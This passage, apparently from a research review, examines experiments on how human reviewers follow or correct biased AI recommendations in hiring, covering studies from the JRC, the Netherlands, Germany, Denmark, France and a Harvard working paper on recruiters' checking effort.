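In the conclusion to the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues write that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. When asked about their preferences beforehand, about 51% of professionals preferred men and 60% preferred Germans. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, although the job was adding up numbers.

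An AI's bias can combine with a reviewer's in two ways. Suppose that, without AI advice, one reviewer picks the woman in 60% of pairs of one man and one woman, and another picks her in 40%. Both then get an AI that always recommends the man. If the AI influences them equally, their rates might fall to 55% and 35%, and the gap between them stays at 20 points. If each accepts only advice that fits their own preference, the first stays at 60% while the second drops to, say, 30%, so the advice widens the gap to 30 points.

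The regressions are consistent with the AI's recommendations shifting choices by about the same amount whatever professionals preferred. The researchers plotted how often professionals chose women, or Italians, against how strongly they had said they preferred them. Those with stronger preferences for a group chose it more often, but the slopes were about the same with no AI, a fair AI and a generic AI.

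People who shared the generic AI's preferences could have agreed with it more often without being more influenced by it. In the equal-push example, the colleague picks the man in 65% of pairs and the first professional picks him in 45%. The colleague's adherence is 20 points higher, but the AI moved both of them by five points. She would have agreed with the AI more often than the first professional even if neither had seen its advice. The researchers may be right about adherence, but selective adherence is a claim about influence, which their regressions do not show.

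Comparisons between groups of professionals are also inconclusive. The generic AI moved male professionals' choices towards men more than it moved female professionals' choices. Selective adherence would predict this, but the men had leaned towards women when choosing alone. On nationality, Gaudeul and colleagues contradict themselves. They first report that the generic AI changed Italian professionals' choices more than Germans', which would mean that the people who did not share its bias adopted more of it. In the next section, they write that it influenced Germans more.

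The measure of preferences also has weaknesses. Personnel staff said they preferred men, but they accounted for most of the preference for women in choices made without AI, since bank staff showed no preference by gender. In one regression on those choices, stated gender preferences had almost no effect, so they are poorly suited to detecting selective adherence. Stated nationality preferences predicted choices better, but they overlapped heavily with the professionals' own nationality, which makes it difficult to separate preferences people would admit to from unacknowledged ones.

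In the Washington experiment, reviewers followed severe bias equally far in both directions for well-paid jobs. Like the parallel slopes, this suggests that an AI's influence isn't mainly limited to people who already agree with it. The two experiments differ widely in how far the AI moved people, but neither gives good evidence that it mainly moves those who already agree.

#### Whether a fair AI could make prejudice more precise

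The researchers also tested a less obvious danger, which they took from the economist T. A. Khan. A prejudiced employer who has to guess applicants' ability will sometimes overestimate people from the group she dislikes. An accurate AI removes those mistakes, which had helped that group.

Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and an employer hires the man unless the woman seems at least two points better. A fair and accurate AI predicts a gap of one point, so the employer hires the man. Without the AI, the employer might estimate 8 for the woman and 5 for the man, and hire the woman.

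If this happened in the experiment, professionals' preferences should have mattered more with an AI than without one. They did not, and Gaudeul and colleagues say in the conference paper that this eases the concern. But the reassurance is weak, because Khan's argument applies to employers who trust an AI's judgement of ability and then add their own prejudice, and these professionals hardly used the AI's judgement. A fair AI that reviewers trusted more might still have the effect he describes.

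#### Two summaries of one experiment

The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, which ran the study, described it rather differently in two publications. *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" and did so in line with their discriminatory preferences. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was fair, and that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

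Someone who read only the first statement would worry that staff are prejudiced, rather than too trusting, as the second suggests. Both statements describe the same 55%, a figure neither article gives. "Just as likely to follow" here means about equally unlikely to follow.

The first summary is closer to what professionals did with individual recommendations. But it also suggests that they ignored the AI in order to discriminate, which doesn't fit the finding that personal preferences had as much effect on professionals who received no advice. The second summary better describes the outcome for applicants, because the generic AI shifted choices towards the groups it favoured.

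### Selective adherence in a school board task

Better evidence for selective adherence comes from outside recruitment. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people in the Netherlands to act as school board members who could keep only two of three teachers finishing a trial year. The researchers based the task on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher with a good reputation who lost her job because of an algorithm's score.

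For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants learned that the score came from a machine learning algorithm, and others that it came from consultants. Both groups read that it was 95% accurate.

The two kinds of evidence always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation and sometimes had the best. Participants had to decide whether to dismiss her or the teacher the personnel officer had criticised.

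In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, only 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did when it came from consultants. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead. If people had picked at random, a third of them would have dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, so they were overruling the score deliberately.

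Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as evidence against automation bias. It shows at least that people can resist an algorithm when the file contains a clear reason to. The Washington reviewers had no such reason because their candidates were evenly matched.

In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, the researchers changed one name. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher was called El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. The other participants saw only typical Dutch surnames. People were more likely to follow the low score when it matched the stereotype. Whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants made no significant difference.

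This finding may reflect participants' own preferences rather than their use of the advice. Only the lowest-scoring teacher had the Moroccan surname, so a participant who was more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher, whatever her score, would appear to follow the score more closely. Telling the two explanations apart would also require a condition in which the Moroccan-Dutch teacher has the highest score.

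Some research on American courts does compare advice in both directions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe experiments by Green and Chen in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants relied more on an algorithm when it rated a Black defendant high risk or a White defendant low risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite Stevenson's study of court records from Kentucky, where judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for White defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. The judges were making real decisions, but other differences between the cases could explain this pattern.

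The third school board experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found neither the effect of the name nor automation bias. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities discriminated against minorities and used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms.

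That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the researchers did not test any civil servants before the scandal. Civil servants might already have been less inclined than the general public to act on stereotypes. They might also have guessed what a study with an algorithm and a Moroccan surname was about and answered accordingly. Selective adherence may well occur in hiring, but the evidence for it comes from other kinds of decision, and it did not appear in the largest of these three experiments.

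### What the professionals said about employers and overriding

According to the European Commission's page on the project, the Joint Research Centre also wanted to know whether people who discriminate with an AI's help do so intentionally or because they trust the AI too much or too little. This is difficult to learn from choices alone, so the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each. The interviewees repeated one of the choices while thinking aloud, then discussed how the AI had reached its recommendation. Seven of them, all from Italy, later joined group discussions.

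The interviewees' accounts may be unreliable. In the questionnaire after the main experiment, professionals who had used the generic AI rated it as highly for fairness as others rated the fair AI, despite the warning. How much people said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it. The Washington reviewers were also unreliable judges of how advice influenced them. The interviewees were also volunteers, so they may have been more interested in AI than most of their colleagues.

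The interviews are more useful as evidence of how professionals see their job, and interviewees repeatedly mentioned employers' interests. They distinguished their own prejudices from those of their organisation and of society, and generally put the organisation's instructions first. Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One German interviewee, considering whose side the AI should take, said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by an AI.

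Gaudeul and colleagues conclude from this that overseers go along with an AI's discrimination when it serves their organisation's norms and goals, but the choices in the experiment don't show this. Professionals earned more by hiring people who did more sums, so their own pay stood in for an employer's profit, and the generic AI gave the more profitable advice. If they had put profit first, they should have followed that advice much more than they did.

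Reviewers might still follow AI recommendations more often in real workplaces than in the experiments. An employer chooses the screening tool and tells staff to use it, so a reviewer who defers to company policy may treat the tool's recommendation as part of that policy. The final choice would then reflect the employer's preferences as well as the reviewer's own and the AI's bias.

Interviewees explained when they would overrule an AI mostly by pointing to information it could not have. They were happy to let it process data, less happy to let it guide a decision, and least happy to let it judge soft qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. One said staff at their workplace could depart from a risk score if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their view. Others said the stakes mattered, and that they might trust an AI with a small loan but not a large one.

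Several also thought that people were better than an AI at seeing how an applicant's characteristics fit together. Age, for example, means something different depending on a person's education and career. The researchers note that this belief came partly from their own display, which showed a separate plus or minus for each characteristic. The underlying model did combine the characteristics in complex ways. Professionals may therefore have overruled the AI partly to account for combinations that the model already took into account.

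Interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and the researchers also recommend providing it. The interviewees' own reasons for overriding it, such as a missing fact or a high-stakes decision, can all justify overruling an AI in a particular case, but none would lead a reviewer to correct an AI that leans slightly towards men in every close decision.

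## The view that human reviewers can reduce an AI's bias

A reviewer can reduce discrimination without recognising it. She could make the outcome fairer by lowering a score that looks too generous or finding a good candidate the AI missed. Two studies offer evidence that this happens. In a German experiment, people who could edit an algorithm's scores undid some of its bias against Turkish applicants. On a Danish job portal, recruiters contacted a more even mix of men and women than the AI put at the top of its lists. Both effects were partial, and the Danish recruiters may not have been correcting the AI.

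### Editing an algorithm's scores

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) invited 260 German speakers to test a hiring algorithm, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The participants were 31 years old on average, nearly half were students, and 61% had never taken part in a hiring process.

Participants screened applicants for two jobs, a manager of AI projects and a software developer. For each job, they saw eight men on one page, each with a photo, name, age, degrees and previous positions. Five of the men appeared to be German, two to have a Turkish background and one to have neither. A slider beside each man showed how well he fitted the job, from 0 to 100%, and participants could move any of the sliders.

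The researchers wrote the applications for pairs of equally qualified applicants. Two men in a pair might differ only in whether a former job title was in German or English. On each page, two of the four pairs consisted of a German and a Turkish applicant. Half of the participants used an unbiased algorithm, which scored the members of a pair within two points of each other. The other half used an algorithm that scored the Turkish applicant 10% lower.

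Participants then saw two finalists. They believed that the algorithm had taken their edits into account, but the researchers had chosen the finalists in advance, and in the biased version neither was a Turkish applicant. Participants could say that they were satisfied or name one factor that should count for more, such as experience or diversity of background, but they could not replace a finalist. The experiment therefore measured how people changed scores and whether they objected to the result, but not whom they would have chosen.

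#### How much bias remained

Participants changed the biased algorithm's scores by an average of 11.8 points and the unbiased algorithm's by 9.5, so their changes were about a quarter larger when there was a bias to correct. (The researchers describe these figures as totals for all eight applicants, but they only make sense as averages per applicant, because some individual applicants' scores were cut by more than that.) The difference was statistically significant but small. Which algorithm people used explained less than 2% of the variation in how much they edited, and most of the editing would have happened even without the bias.

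On average, participants' edits reduced the bias, lowering the German applicants' scores and slightly raising those of the Turkish applicants. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach give no figure for the bias that remained, but their table of average edits allows an estimate if one treats the 10% penalty as 10 points.

| | Biased algorithm | Unbiased algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| German lead before editing | 10 points | about 0 |
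| Shift towards the Turkish applicant | 5.9 points | 1.7 points |
| German lead after editing | 4.1 points | about −1.7 points |

Participants' edits were equal to 59% of the bias, but some of this shift was not a response to bias, because people who used the unbiased algorithm also moved scores slightly in favour of Turkish applicants. After editing, Turkish applicants were about 5.8 points worse off with the biased algorithm than with the unbiased one. This gap is 58% of the original 10 points, which is roughly comparable to a pass-through of 0.58, although the experiment had no group that worked unaided, so the unbiased algorithm serves as the baseline. The pass-through for severe bias in the Washington experiment's well-paid jobs was 0.81.

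The estimate could be off by a point or two because the unbiased scores within a pair were not always identical. Participants also varied widely around the average. Some raised a Turkish applicant's score, and others cut it, in a few cases to zero.

Participants' edits helped one Turkish applicant more than the other. With the biased algorithm, edits closed 8.8 points of the 10-point gap in the pair listed first in the results, but only 2.9 in the other pair. In that second pair, the Turkish applicant's score changed by about the same amount whichever algorithm participants had. Perhaps people concentrated on the strongest candidates, but the researchers did not test this.

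Participants also edited more when choosing a manager than when choosing a software developer. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that people knew less about software development and therefore stayed closer to the number they were shown, which psychologists call anchoring. The researchers did not ask participants how well they understood either job. If this explanation is right, reviewers will correct an AI least in the jobs they know least about, where they may also most want its help.

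Even a large correction to a score may not change who gets an interview. An employer who invites the highest scorers will still rank a Turkish applicant below an equally good German if the correction leaves a four-point gap between them. The correction matters only when it is large enough to change the order, or when the cut-off falls between the old score and the new one.

The task also made correction fairly easy. Participants saw two nearly identical applications on one page, with scores 10 points apart. Real applicants are rarely so similar. A slider may also have helped by letting participants disagree with the algorithm slightly, whereas the Washington reviewers had to accept or reject each recommended candidate. Neither experiment varied the format, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the difference in their results.

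#### Correcting scores without noticing a pattern

At the end, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked participants whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants. Of the 130 people who had used the biased one, 54 said yes and 76, or nearly 60%, said no.

Even 54 is probably too high a count of the people who noticed the bias. Among the 130 who had used the unbiased algorithm, 15 also said that it favoured Germans. If the same share of people using the biased algorithm would have said this regardless of what they saw, only about a third of them noticed the bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* points out that the question may have suggested the answer, and that some people may have said yes because it seemed the decent thing to say.

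People who noticed the bias did not edit more than those who didn't, in either round. But people who were unhappy with the finalists were more likely to report bias. In the manager round, 43 of the 83 dissatisfied participants (52%) reported it, compared with 11 of the 47 satisfied ones (23%). The difference was similar in the developer round.

In the abstract, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach write that reduced reliance on the algorithm led people to notice the bias. This claim is too strong, because noticing the bias was linked to dissatisfaction but not to editing. Noticing the bias could also have caused the dissatisfaction, since anyone who saw that no Turkish applicant reached the final would have had a good reason to be dissatisfied.

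Their explanation for the missing link with editing is that participants may have fixed a score because it did not match a particular man's qualifications, without realising that the algorithm was treating a whole group unfairly. If so, a reviewer can reduce discrimination just by comparing applicants carefully, even if she never suspects the tool of bias.

The evidence for this is incomplete, though, because the researchers counted edits in any direction. A participant who raised the German scores counted as editing just as much as one who raised the Turkish ones. People who noticed the bias might have edited the scores as much as others did, but in ways that better corrected the bias.

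Correcting a bias without noticing it also has a practical drawback, because nobody reports the problem. Participants were dissatisfied with 60% of the biased selections and 50% of the unbiased ones, a modest difference. Across both groups, only 44 of the 286 complaints asked for more applicants from different backgrounds, while 101 asked for more previous experience. People who missed the bias rated the algorithm's fairness at 3.8 out of 5, slightly higher than the 3.7 from people whose algorithm was unbiased. An employer that surveyed its reviewers would hear from most of them that the biased tool was fine.

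#### Attitudes towards Turkish people

Participants also answered questions about their feelings towards Turkish people and their views of Turkish men as managers. Those with more negative feelings were less likely to report that the algorithm favoured Germans. The correlation was 0.18, and these feelings explained about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Positive feelings and views of Turkish managers had no reliable link with whether participants reported the bias.

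This analysis appears to include all 260 participants, since the reported p-value fits that sample size, not 130. Half of them had no bias to notice, so those who answered "yes" were mistaken. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how readily people suspect discrimination against Turkish people, not only how well they detect it.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also tested for selective adherence by checking whether people's attitudes predicted how much they edited. The one significant correlation out of six was in the manager round, where people with warmer feelings towards Turkish people made more changes. The researchers count this as evidence of selective adherence, but one result in six is weak evidence, and it again concerns the amount of editing, not its direction.

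### Searching beyond the AI's list

Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which also finds candidates for employers. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy.

In 2023 Jobindex added an AI recommender. When a recruiter opens a vacancy, she first sees a list of the 100 CVs that the AI ranks as the best matches. She can look through the list before running her own searches, or skip straight to her own searches. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters looked at the AI's list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for the other 21,695.

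#### The fairness measure

Kaya and Bogers measure fairness by conditional demographic parity, which compares women's and men's chances of selection within a pool of candidates:

parity ratio = P(selected | woman in the pool) ÷ P(selected | man in the pool)

A ratio of 1 means women and men in the pool were equally likely to be selected. At 0.8, a woman's chance was 80% of a man's. The word "conditional" refers to the choice of pool, which would ideally contain only people qualified for the job.

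For the main results, however, the pool was every CV that was online that month. This makes the measure the same as ordinary demographic parity, which mixes bias with differences in the work that men and women do. If Jobindex advertised many jobs for electricians, a fair recruiter would contact more men than women, and the ratio would fall below 1. The ratios are better for comparing search methods than for measuring discrimination.

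People did not have to state their gender, so Kaya and Bogers inferred it from first names where it was missing. The method was very accurate in tests, and the trends were the same when they analyzed only people who had stated their gender.

#### The results

The AI's "top picks" in the table are its highest-ranked candidates for each vacancy, equal in number to the candidates the recruiter contacted. They show what would have happened if Jobindex had let the AI contact people automatically. The last two columns split the combined process into its two stages.

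| Candidates | Recruiters alone | AI alone | Recruiters with AI | From the AI's list | From later searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's full list of 100 | – | 0.642 | 0.659 | – | – |
| AI's top picks | – | 0.699 | 0.710 | – | – |
| Viewed by recruiters | 0.687 | – | 0.734 | 0.650 | 0.754 |
| Opened for details | 0.693 | – | 0.783 | 0.743 | 0.792 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | – | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.876 |

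Recruiters who used the AI's list and then searched for themselves contacted the fairest set of candidates, with a ratio of 0.854, compared with 0.813 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.699 for the AI's top picks. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together are "more than the sum of" their parts. They report an advantage of 0.063 over recruiters alone, but the two averages differ by 0.041. The 0.063 figure compares only the searches recruiters made after using the list with the searches of recruiters who skipped it.

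The most direct evidence of correction comes from whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list. In the vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791. Their choices closed more than a quarter of the gap to parity, or nearly two-fifths when measured from the full list of 100. The comparison is within the same vacancies, so it does not depend on when recruiters decided to use the AI.

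The ratio also tended to rise as recruiters looked more closely, from the CVs they viewed to those they opened to the candidates they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny made the choices fairer. They also found no sign that fairness made recruiting less effective, since vacancies with a more even mix got at least as many positive replies from candidates.

### Correction or a second search

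Taken at face value, the Danish figures imply a pass-through of about −0.4, which would mean that the AI's bias towards men pushed recruiters towards women. There are more ordinary explanations for much of this result.

One reason for doubt is that Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender, so recruiters could not see whom they were favouring. They could sometimes guess a candidate's gender from the person's career, but they could not simply count the women on the AI's list and then look for more. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for diversity, "consciously or subconsciously", but differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in fairness. Those differences would probably be larger if some recruiters had been trying to balance their lists and others had not.

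Recruiters may instead have been applying their own criteria, which happened to favour men less than the AI's did. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI learned some of its bias from the years before September 2021, when recruiters saw names and photos. Now that recruiters no longer see them, they might choose more fairly than an AI trained on their earlier choices. Combining their choices with the AI's would then reduce the overall bias, even if no one was correcting the AI.

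Candidates benefit either way, but the distinction matters to an employer who hopes to repeat the result. A reviewer who corrects bias should help wherever the AI is biased, while a second search helps only where the reviewer's choices are fairer than the AI's, which is not always the case. LISER (2026), a research institute in Luxembourg, describes a study of an Italian platform for hospitality jobs, where human reviewers were significantly less likely to shortlist migrants than similar applicants. The size of the penalty varied widely among reviewers, and a second search by some of them could make an AI's shortlist less fair.

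#### Why the later searches were fairer

Searches that recruiters made after looking at the AI's list had a ratio of 0.876, compared with 0.813 for searches by recruiters who never looked. Kaya and Bogers think that seeing the recommendations improved the later searches. But the ratio could rise even if recruiters searched as they always do.

Suppose 40 people suit a vacancy, 24 men and 16 women, and a recruiter contacts 10 men and 4 women from the AI's list. That leaves 14 men and 12 women. Women's share of the suitable candidates has risen from 40% to 46%, so an ordinary search of those remaining will turn up a higher proportion of women than it would have at the start.

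This could explain why the later searches were fairer, but not why the whole process was fairer. If the recruiter then contacts half of the remaining people, she will have contacted 17 men and 10 women in all. Women would make up 37% of the total, still below the 40% that an even search without the AI would have produced.

The choice of vacancies may explain more of the overall gain. Recruiters often decided whether to look at the AI's list based on the job's industry and how hard it seemed to fill. The AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710 in the vacancies where recruiters looked and 0.699 across all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped the list. The AI's own recommendations were therefore about 0.03 fairer where recruiters looked, so much of the recruiters' apparent gain of 0.041 from using the AI could come from the kind of job.

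Small differences in the mix of jobs could easily have this effect, because fairness varied widely between occupations. When Kaya and Bogers compared the contacted candidates with the CVs in each job category, the ratio was 0.37 in telecommunications, 0.59 for electricians and 1.39 for senior executives. Men were over-represented in about 85% of the 87 categories, including some where most of the CVs belonged to women, such as nursing and childcare.

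The ratio for recruiters who used the AI also rose over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's top picks also became fairer over that period, even though nobody retrained the model, and the researchers think this may be due to a change in the CVs on the site. That change could have made the recruiters' choices look fairer too.

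Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two researchers with access to the data, so outsiders cannot easily check the analysis. The company has an interest in showing that its recruiters and its AI work well together, but the study also found that the AI alone was the least fair option, which does not help promote the AI. Jobindex could answer the main question by choosing at random which vacancies come with a list.

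### Earlier experiments with biased models

Researchers had already found that the effect of human review varies with the job. According to Kaya and Bogers, in an experiment published in 2019, Peng and colleagues gave people AI-generated slates of candidates with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced slates reduced gender bias in some professions but not in others, where people had strong preferences.

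Peng, Nushi and colleagues later ran an experiment, reported in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), in which American online workers read eight short biographies and picked the four people who belonged to a given occupation, such as surgeon. Each slate was balanced by gender. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a neural network, a simpler "bag-of-words" model, which ignores word order, or a system that chose at random.

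The table shows the percentage of women who were correctly picked minus the percentage of men, for three of the six occupations. Negative numbers mean a bias towards men, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant bias.

| | Paralegals | Surgeons | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 9* | −6 | 10* |
| Neural network alone | 11* | −7* | 3 |
| People with neural network | 3 | −3 | 2 |
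| Bag-of-words model alone | 23* | −16* | 4 |
| People with bag-of-words model | 15* | −16* | 7 |
| People with random advice | 7 | −13* | 3 |

People who worked with the neural network showed no significant bias in any occupation. For paralegals, people and the network together were less biased than either alone. Peng and colleagues found significant bias in the network's own choices for three occupations, although they describe it as unbiased and write that it reduced the human bias. People who worked with the bag-of-words model took on all of its bias towards male surgeons and about two-fifths of its additional bias towards female paralegals.

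I am cautious about the good results for the neural network, because people who got random advice became significantly biased towards male surgeons even though the advice had no significant bias. People's choices can evidently shift by several points for reasons unrelated to the AI's preferences.

Participants also did not reduce the network's bias by picking out its errors. When the bag-of-words model was wrong, they agreed with it 70% to 81% of the time. When the neural network was wrong, they agreed with it 50% to 66% of the time, which was rarely more often than they agreed with random advice. They seem to have relied less on the network in general, and this made them less accurate. The network alone identified 79% to 89% of the right people, depending on the occupation, but participants who used it identified only 61% to 70%. Participants who used the bag-of-words model were more accurate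 than those who used the network, but also more biased.

Peng and colleagues suggest that people trusted the simpler model's choices more because they found them easier to understand. Participants saw only the recommendations, without an explanation or a description of the model, so that impression would have had to come from the choices themselves. Whatever the reason, an employer could not have predicted the outcome from either model's bias alone.

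### When review makes hiring less diverse

In *After the algorithms*, Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) examined job applications and employment records from one of Sweden's largest food retailers as it moved from traditional to algorithmic recruitment. The company wanted more inclusive hiring, but diversity fell, the opposite of what Kaya and Bogers found in Denmark.

Bursell and Roumbanis attribute the fall mainly to an unintended effect of how managers and algorithms interacted, rather than to biased algorithms. They use the term "meta-algorithmic judgment" to describe how recruiting managers respond when part of the process is automated. Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, which includes an interview with Bursell about the research, reported that the AI process had amplified existing patterns. Employers already tended to pass over people with foreign-sounding names, and Bursell had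 wanted to know whether automation would reduce or worsen this.

Kaya and Bogers's Danish data show whom recruiters contacted but not who got the job, while the Swedish data include the people the company hired. An employer could contact a more even mix of people and still hire a less diverse group if managers' preferences determine who is chosen later. Neither study assigned people to different conditions, so other changes at the retailer might have contributed to the Swedish result. But if Bursell and Roumbanis are right about the cause, replacing the algorithm with a fairer one would have made little difference.

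In a 2025 article in a human resource management journal, Wilkens and colleagues examined what might help human reviewers and AI work better together. According to Ruhr University Bochum's summary, *Publication in IJHRM* (2025), AI tools can support decisions that promote diversity only under certain conditions, including explicit company guidelines on diversity. Under these conditions, decision-makers also think more consciously about the information that matters for the job. Connie Zheng, one of the researchers, told ZME Science (*Can AI help us reduce hiring bias*) that AI will not produce more inclusive hiring unless the organisation and its recruiters are "conscious about diversity and justice issues".

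This fits the Joint Research Centre's interviews, in which professionals generally put their organisation's instructions first. A clear instruction might influence such reviewers more than a general duty to oversee the AI.

However, promoting diversity differs from correcting an AI's bias. A recruiter who follows a guideline on hiring more women may choose more women whatever the AI recommends. That would offset a bias against women, but it would not help older applicants if the AI also rated them lower and the guideline did not mention age.

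## Whether the results hold for working recruiters

Most participants in these experiments were not filling a real job. The Washington reviewers were members of the public, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were hiring people to add up numbers. Working recruiters usually choose among unequal candidates, have years of practice, use a tool their employer bought, and often see only the applicants it lets through. Some of these differences should make an AI's bias matter less than it did in the experiments, and others more.

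### Ties between equal candidates

The Washington reviewers lost nothing by accepting the AI's picks, because the candidates were about equally good. An AI's recommendation is arguably a better way to break a tie than flipping a coin, since the tool may have picked up something the reviewer missed. If this objection is right, the 90% figure reflects a sensible way of choosing between similar candidates, and is poor evidence that people would accept an AI's bias when it meant passing over a better one.

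The objection is fair to the reviewer, but if an employer settles every tie in favour of White candidates, Black candidates lose jobs even though each decision looks reasonable. That employer is choosing by race and can't cite any difference in qualifications as a defence, so one-sided tie-breaks alone can be unlawful discrimination. Regulators' four-fifths (80%) rule of thumb is based only on selection rates, however defensible each choice was. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) applies it under Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination.

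It doesn't take many ties to breach the rule. Suppose equal numbers of people from groups A and B apply, and the employer chooses evenly between the groups whenever one candidate is clearly better. If a share *t* of decisions are ties and A wins all of them, then

B's selection rate ÷ A's selection rate = (1 − *t*) ÷ (1 + *t*)

If reviewers always follow an AI that recommends A in ties, and split their other decisions evenly between A and B, B's selection rate falls below 80% of A's once ties make up more than one decision in nine. Reviewers with a pass-through of 0.8 would choose A in 90% of ties, which would raise that threshold to about one decision in seven.

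So the objection limits what the Washington result shows about people's judgement, but the result still implies harm when candidates are about equally qualified. Whether the harm extends to other cases depends on whether recruiters follow the AI when it recommends a weaker candidate.

### When the AI recommends the weaker candidate

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) ran an experiment with 694 French professionals who screened applicants as part of their work. About half had at least three years' experience. Each read an advertisement for a personnel manager and two short résumés. One résumé matched the advertisement exactly, and the other showed less suitable experience, education, and language and management skills.

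Some participants got no advice. Others read a recommendation for one of the two candidates, either from the head of a recruitment agency or from an algorithm by an invented start-up called HR Predict. They then scored both candidates out of 10 and ranked them.

Without advice, 35.8% of participants ranked the weaker candidate first. When the algorithm recommended that candidate, 55.4% did. When the human expert gave the same bad advice, 40% did, which was not clearly different from the rate without advice. Yet participants said they trusted the expert more than the algorithm, so, like some of the Washington reviewers, they misjudged what had influenced them.

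Pass-through for the algorithm's bad advice was (55.4 − 35.8) ÷ (100 − 35.8) = 0.31, well below the 0.81 for severe bias in the Washington experiment's well-paid jobs. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to unequal candidates, but its direction fits the idea that people resist the AI more when following it means choosing a weaker candidate. Even so, participants given the bad advice chose the weaker candidate more often than the better one.

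Good advice improved participants' rankings much less than bad advice worsened them. The published totals imply that roughly 31% of participants still ranked the weaker candidate first when the algorithm recommended the stronger one, only slightly fewer than with no advice.

The weaker candidate was less obviously weak than one would expect from the design. Without advice, more than a third of professionals preferred that candidate's résumé, and the two candidates' average scores were only about half a point apart. Many participants may have seen the two as nearly tied. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux also suggest that people might have assumed the algorithm had noticed something they had missed. That assumption would be reasonable with an unfamiliar tool, and hard to dismiss in a real office.

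People overrule an algorithm when they have an explicit reason, such as the written criticism in the Dutch school board task. Résumés rarely give such a reason. They list jobs and degrees, and recruiters have to judge for themselves which list is worse.

Experience did not protect the French professionals either. Those with more recruiting expertise were somewhat more likely to choose the weaker candidate on the algorithm's advice, and so were those who thought their own judgement better than the algorithm's. This analysis was exploratory, and the paper gives two different sample sizes for it, so it is weak evidence that experts do worse, but it gives no support to the idea that expertise solves the problem.

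None of these experiments tested group bias directly, because the researchers did not vary the candidates' race or gender. When a tool recommends a weaker man over a stronger woman, the reviewer has a reason to object, but the recommendation may also match the reviewer's own preferences. No experiment described here separates those two influences while also varying how much weaker the recommended candidate is.

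### Accuracy and effort

A recruiter has to decide how hard to check the AI as well as whether to follow it. In the Harvard Business School working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied how the AI's quality affects how hard recruiters check it.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, and decided whom to interview. The only criterion was mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he could check every decision against a test score.

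Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them which AI they had. They got feedback on the first 12 applications. The table covers the other 32 and includes only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Except for adherence, the figures for AI users are the average for recruiters who worked alone plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.

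| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI right over 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed it more and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% accurate AI. Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model in which recruiters check the AI only when it is likely enough to be wrong to justify the effort.

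Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, careful reading always gives the right answer, and the effort of reading subtracts 0.1. When the AI has a 75% chance of being right about an applicant, following it is worth 0.75 on average and reading is worth 0.9, so she reads. When the AI has a 95% chance of being right, following it is worth 0.95, so she stops reading. Her decisions are therefore worse with the more accurate AI, because she is wrong 5% of the time when she follows it and never wrong when she reads.

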